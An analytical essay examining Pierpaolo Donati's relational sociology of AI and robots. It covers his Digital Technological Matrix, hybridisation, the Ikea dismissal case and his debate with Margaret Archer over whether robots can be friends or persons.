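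Donati also already had most of the concepts he needed. He calls the cultural code behind digital technology the Digital Technological Matrix, and takes the idea of a "matrix" from his 2010 book on the theological matrix. His account of change comes from Archer. When a school introduces a robot into a class, for example, everyone's position in the network shifts. Teachers and pupils respond, and their responses alter the culture around them, which starts another cycle. New software can set off the same process, starting with a change in culture.

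### After Archer

Archer died on 21 May 2023. In a 2024 essay on her idea of the person, Donati praises her for refusing to treat people as products of society. But he thinks she tended to identify each person with one type of reflexivity, though people switch between types, and that she underrated how much a family or a gang shapes its members' inner conversations.

Donati's most striking evidence comes from interviews that Ferrito and colleagues held with men who had committed murder. The men reflected on themselves, as Archer's theory predicts, but they rebuilt their identities largely by thinking about others, including the pain of the victims' families. Donati concludes that reflecting on relations differs in kind from reflecting on oneself. The interviews support a weaker claim, that the two are hard to separate in practice.

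Donati divides Archer's work into two periods, with the break around 2018, when she began to extend personhood to robots. He blames this on an older fault in her theory, which located the person in a mental capacity to act in the first person. His explanation has some merit, because a machine might in principle have such a capacity. However, he also reports that in *Being Human* (2000) she argued that the sense of self comes from bodily practice in the world, before language or society. That theory seems to make robot persons harder to accept, so her later position looks like more of a change of mind than he allows.

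The same year, Donati published a short book of his own on the subject, *Being Human in a Virtual Society* (2024). It describes a coming "Matrix Land" in which algorithms govern people's sense of time and space, and people come to regard what once seemed real as imagination. He still uses Archer's concept of morphogenesis in a section on hybridisation, and then proposes what he calls "relational humanism".

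## What does Donati argue about AI and robots, and does it hold?

Donati mainly asks how AI and robots change the relations between people, and is much less interested in how closely the machines resemble people. In his chapter for the Vatican conference book, he imagines a football team with a robot goalkeeper that stops every shot, and asks how the human players would behave if both teams had one. He doesn't answer, but presumably nobody would score, the strikers would stop shooting and the match would lose its point, whether or not the goalkeepers could think.

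In his 2024 book, Donati was still asking how new technologies "modify the human person and her relational life", and he set aside whether a robot could emulate the human mind ("this is not my problem"). Carrigan (2024) quotes the passage in *The basic sociological problem of artificial intelligence*. Donati's choice of question is sensible for a sociologist, who can study how a care robot changes a hospital ward without first settling what consciousness is. But he doesn't always stick to it, because when he denies that robots can be friends, he is making a claim about what machines are.

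### The Digital Technological Matrix

Donati thinks digital technology comes with a worldview, which he calls the Digital Technological Matrix (DTM). The term covers the machines and programs, but he mainly uses it for a "symbolic code", a set of symbols and the rules for interpreting events by them. Like the theological matrix of his 2010 book, the DTM deals with ultimate questions. In his reading, its answer is that humanity and the cosmos evolve indefinitely, without a creator. His example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's remark that human beings are "Nature's beautiful glitch".

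Donati compares the DTM's influence to that of money. He argues that money made power, influence and even moral commitment serve its own logic in modern societies, and that digital code now does the same to ideas such as justice, honesty and worth. He presents this as a trend and accepts that several matrices coexist in any society.

The comparison with money suggests a narrower claim that researchers could test. If a care home's software records every visit in minutes, the staff may come to judge their work by the minutes. The religious half of the idea is harder to support. One philosopher's phrase is poor evidence of what programmers believe, let alone their programs' users, and streaming Mass does not show that a parish has changed its beliefs about creation. Donati offers no way to tell whether the DTM is displacing other world views or just existing beside them.

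### Hybridisation

Donati uses "hybridisation" to mean the mixing of digital machines, and their ways of operating, with the human side of social life. People who deal with machines all day pick up some of the machines' way of communicating and then use it with one another. He gives the example of a blogger who says, "I do not use the blog; I am the blog". The blog began as a means of reaching readers, but it now sets the norms for how the blogger relates to them, and communication has become valuable in itself, with no definite goal. In Donati's four-part scheme, the means (A) has taken over the norms (I) and the value (L), and the purpose (G) is missing.

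How far this goes depends on how people reflect, and here Donati adapts Archer's types of reflexivity. Suppose three people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister. Donati would call the reflexivity of one who does whatever it suggests dependent on the machine, that of one who treats it as a reference book autonomous, and that of one who keeps asking whether the conversations are helping with her sister, and changes how she uses it, critical. He also describes people so absorbed in their routines with a machine that they stop reflecting, and others who haphazardly mix digital and ordinary ways of relating.

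Archer found the word "hybridity" unhelpful. She argued that humans have been hybrids throughout recorded history, because herding improved their diet and made them taller, and that pacemakers only continue the process. This counts against part of Donati's scheme, because he includes medical repair as one type of hybridisation. It doesn't affect the case of the blogger, whose body hasn't changed.

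In the chapter, Donati mistakenly describes the internet as a quantum network that transmits information in qubits, and says that it therefore "dematerialises" human action. The ordinary internet carries classical bits as electrical, optical or radio signals. Qubits, the units of quantum information, travel only over specialised and mostly experimental links. Elsewhere in the chapter, he correctly describes digital code as sequences of 0 and 1. The error has little effect on his wider argument, which doesn't need quantum physics: people do meet online without their bodies being in the same place, and that might matter.

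His evidence for hybridisation is uneven. Much of it is general claims, such as that people expect more from technology and less from each other. The best evidence is a study of British bank branches by Laaser and Bolton (2017), who found that electronic performance monitoring had made relations between co-workers more detached and quarrelsome. But the software came with a stricter style of management, which might have had the same effect if the monitoring had been done with paper records.

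Chatbots allow a more direct test. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, who were randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialise less with other people. This is roughly what Donati would expect, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The type of voice and conversation also made some difference, which fits his view that design matters.

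Other recent work draws finer distinctions than Donati does, and a broad term like hybridisation makes them easy to miss. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a theoretical paper, separates generative AI's effects on what people produce, the contexts they act in and how they relate to themselves. It associates companion chatbots with the last of these. *Compagni artificiali?*, an Italian article on mental-health chatbots, draws on relational sociology but treats the chatbots as part of an "ecology of care" rather than as replacements for human ties.

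### Three scenarios and a method of steering

Donati sketches three ways a society might respond to AI and robots. In the adaptive scenario, people take up technologies as opportunities arise and try to limit the harm. In the turbulent scenario, they welcome every mixture of human and machine as progress, without settling moral norms in advance. In the relationally steered scenario, makers and users design technologies together to help produce relational goods. A care home in the first scenario might buy companion robots and deal with complaints as they came in. In the second, it might encourage residents to count the robots as family. In the third, it might give robots the fetching and lifting so that nurses had more time to talk.

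Donati thinks the third path is possible, though much harder than harm reduction, and that it is the one that leads to a good life. The boundary between the two is less clear than he suggests, since a home that investigates why its residents have fewer visitors is both reducing harm and attending to relations.

His method for the third path has three steps, and he refers readers to his 1991 book for the details, so it is much older than his interest in AI:

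- **Observation** defines the problem in terms of the relations around it.
- **Diagnosis** asks whether the AI is producing relational goods or evils there.
- **Guidance** changes the AI so that people can manage those relations better.

Donati applies this to a self-driving car. The AI has to detect the people and objects around the car, work out how they relate to one another and to the person in the driver's seat, and calculate how those relations could change in the near future. It then has to recognise possible collisions and adjust the car's behaviour, while enabling the person to intervene.

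This is a disappointing example, because any driving system has to perceive, predict and plan. The "relations" here are mostly distances and speeds, which an engineer would include without knowing Donati's work. A more relational question would be whether parents on a street let their children play outside once the cars drive themselves. The example is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 article, which says that machines lack the potential for relational steering. Perhaps he means that the machine calculates while people do the relational steering, which would fit his demand that managers supervise it. He admits that he knows of no practical examples already in place.

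### The Ikea dismissal

Donati illustrates the need for supervision with a dismissal at an Ikea store near Milan. In his version, an algorithm assigned a 7 a.m. shift to a separated mother of two children, one of them disabled. She told the manager she could not work it, and he said he would consider her situation. She arrived at 9, when her old shift had started, and on 21 November 2017 "the algorithm worked on its own and fired her". He adds that the company did not review the decision and went on dismissing others who had not complied with the algorithm.

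Two news reports describe more human involvement and don't mention an algorithm. According to The Local's *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother* (2017), Ikea gave her a warning for twice ignoring the timetable, then sent a dismissal letter. Diocesi di Torino's *29 novembre 2017 Rassegna stampa nazionale* (2017) reprints a report from *la Repubblica* in which she says that managers passed her from one to another until she decided to work her old hours.

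Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, licenziati una madre con figlio disabile e padre per 5 minuti* quotes a report in *La Stampa* that an algorithm set the shifts of Ikea's 6,500 Italian employees every six months, using customer flow, staff numbers and each department's needs. The father in the headline was dismissed in Bari and, according to his union, had overstayed a break by five minutes.

The mother sued for discrimination and lost. Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata* reports that the judge found Ikea had asked other coordinators to be flexible and had met 15 of the 17 requests she considered essential. The judge also found that she had twice set her own hours without telling her manager, the first time without a specific family need, and had once closed her till at the restaurant's busiest hour to take a break. A Milan labour judge upheld the ruling in November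 2018, according to ANSA (2018).

Software produced a timetable, and people argued over it, adjusted it and enforced it, so the case does not show an algorithm dismissing anyone. A lawful dismissal can still be harsh, and Donati may be right that the relations in that store had gone badly wrong. But he warns that companies will blame algorithms for inhuman decisions, whereas Ikea defended this decision as its own and blamed the employee. He calls the algorithm's personality "a convenient managerial fiction", yet his account of the case depends on it. The case is also awkward for his remedy, because human managers with the power to change the employee's shifts were involved throughout.

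### Are official principles "wishful thinking"?

Donati lists three sets of official principles, from the European Union's expert group on AI, a European Parliament study of robotics law and Britain's House of Lords. He considers them important but says they risk being "wishful thinking". He argues that they are hard to apply without a clear account of what a human being is, and that they give too little weight to people's relations.

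The second complaint is partly fair. Privacy, autonomy and control over one's data mostly protect individuals, and a chatbot could respect all three while its users gradually stopped calling their friends. But one item in his own list, from the robotics study, is to prevent the use of technology "to promote the loss of social ties", which is already a principle about relations. His first complaint also creates a difficulty, because governments can often agree to protect privacy without agreeing on what a person is. If they had to settle that first, they might never write the rules.

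### Can a robot be a friend?

Donati accepts that people can have something like a social relation with a robot. He quotes Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, who say that social robots can form "quasi-social relationships as pseudo-persons" with their users. A child who calls a robot a best friend may have useful and satisfying exchanges with it. But Donati says that calling this friendship reduces friendship to communication. He argues that the meaning of a communication depends on the relation in which it takes place, and that the relation depends on who is in it. He says a robot cannot be a relational subject because it cannot form a "we" by reflecting on the relation.

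Archer makes the opposite case in the same book. She identifies friendship by what it generates, above all trust, reciprocity and a shared orientation to the goals of joint action. In her thought experiment, Homer, a medical researcher, works with Ali, his robot assistant. At first Ali only runs large computations on the incidence of a tumour. They then realise that they also need qualitative data. Ali lacks the software for this, so he reads evaluations of the available programs and takes responsibility for extending the project. Later he rewrites parts of his own programming, makes mistakes and corrects them. Neither could take away a share of what they have achieved together. Each has his own reason to continue, as Homer may be thinking of his dead mother and Ali of keeping his job.

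Archer then takes on three objections:

- **Robots have no morals.** Much of modern life runs on regulations that people obey to avoid a fine, without endorsing them, so the lack of moral feeling separates robots from humans less than it once did.
- **Robots have no emotions.** People keep spare light bulbs because they care about having light, and they feel nothing much about it. A concern is enough to make someone act.
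- **Robots are not conscious.** Archer replies that an inner conversation is only speaking and listening by turns, and a robot that can do both with others could, in principle, do both with itself.

She also reverses the order in which a self develops. A child develops an "I" before a "we", but a robot would first develop a "we" by working with a human, and its "I" would grow out of that.

Archer assumes much of what her thought experiment should establish. She writes that Ali "wanted to help his boss", which is exactly what a sceptic would question. Her point about light bulbs is better, but someone who buys them without emotion can still be miserable in the dark, and it is unclear what would be bad for Ali. But AI agents in 2026 routinely choose software, revise their methods and correct their errors, so much of what Ali does is no longer fiction. Whether doing it amounts to friendship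 is still disputed.

Archer and Donati both think that friendship emerges between the parties and produces relational goods. Archer infers the friendship from the goods, so if trust and reciprocity appear, she thinks it doesn't matter what the parties are made of. Donati starts with the parties and concludes that a relation with a robot cannot produce relational goods, even if it produces something that looks like them. Archer is arguably the more consistent relational sociologist here, since Donati's argument depends on the nature of the individuals.

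Archer and Donati are closer on the legal status of robots than one might expect. Archer wanted robots to have rights, and the neglected rights she listed include passports, bank accounts, marriage and church membership. But she thought European proposals for "electronic persons" served mainly to protect designers and sellers from liability, an objection similar to Donati's complaint about managers and their algorithms.

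### Does his denial follow?

In the 2021 chapter, Donati rests his denial on supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, if two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. In symbols, for any *x* and *y*:

B(*x*) = B(*y*) ⇒ A(*x*) = A(*y*)

The total price of a shopping basket supervenes on its contents in this way, because at the same shop two baskets with the same contents cost the same. Donati needs a different claim, that a relation with a different basis must itself be different:

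B(*x*) ≠ B(*y*) ⇒ A(*x*) ≠ A(*y*)

This doesn't follow from the first, because two baskets with different contents can cost the same. A robot's circuits may well make friendship impossible, but supervenience can't show that they do. Donati adds in a note that the two relations would be equivalent if the robot were human, which may be true but has no bearing on a robot that isn't human.

Donati makes a better argument in his 2019 article. He concedes that nobody can rule out future robots that think of themselves in the first person, which was one of Archer's main conditions for personhood. But he replies that people also have relational reflexivity, and judge their relations good or bad by how others behave. This is at least relevant to friendship, because friends notice when something has gone wrong between them and try to fix it.

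It is unclear whether machines must lack relational reflexivity. Carrigan (2023), in *The relational possibilities of generative AI in knowledge production*, wondered whether it might emerge when several people work with the same chatbot over time. A few months later, in *The (thin) relational reflexivity of working with conversational agents* (2024), he called what he found when working with Anthropic's Claude fragile and thin, but found it hard to deny that Claude was oriented towards a task. That is weak evidence of relational reflexivity, since a task is not a relation. But if Donati means something a machine could show in its behaviour, he can't rule it out in advance.

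Donati could reply that behaviour isn't enough. He says that the link between a human organism and its reflexivity has no functional equivalent in any machine, and that the puzzles of relations with robots are "games, not the stakes of serious life". The point about stakes is the most promising, because a friend can be hurt and it isn't obvious that a robot has anything to lose. But he doesn't explain why only organisms can have something at stake, so his argument again rests on the difference in bodies. He also admits that people often fail to reflect adequately on their relations. His confidence also varies. In 2019 he was sure that a machine could never do it, but in 2021 he called human friendship with robots "unlikely" on one page and ruled out any shared relational good on another.

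His "quasi-social" category survives these objections better, and others have reached similar ideas. Morgan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from the same research group, describes a care robot as "a new kind of friendly tool" and suggests that designers might give it small imperfections so that people warm to it. Hornsby, in a thesis, calls such relationships "quasi-friendships", in which people can imagine that the conditions of friendship hold when they don't, and distinguishes users who are playing a game from those who are deluded. Munn and Weijers (2025) disagree, and in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* they use a new view of friendship to argue that humans and AI can already be friends.

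### His position since 2024

Donati's book *Being Human in a Virtual Society* largely keeps to these views. Its contents list shows that the headings of the first chapter follow those of the 2019 article almost one for one, although he now asks whether "morphogenesis of the human" would be a better description than transcending the human. In the last heading, he says that human beings transcend themselves in social relations, not in themselves or in technologies.

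Carrigan (2025), in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, finds the book's relational humanism useful for resisting legal claims of LLM personhood. Following Donati, he argues that people who define humanity by individual capacities will have to revise their definition each time a machine acquires another one. This is a weakness of older humanism. But Donati explains why robots cannot join human relations by pointing to relational reflexivity, which is also a capacity that individuals have to varying degrees, so he too would have to revise his position if a machine learned it.
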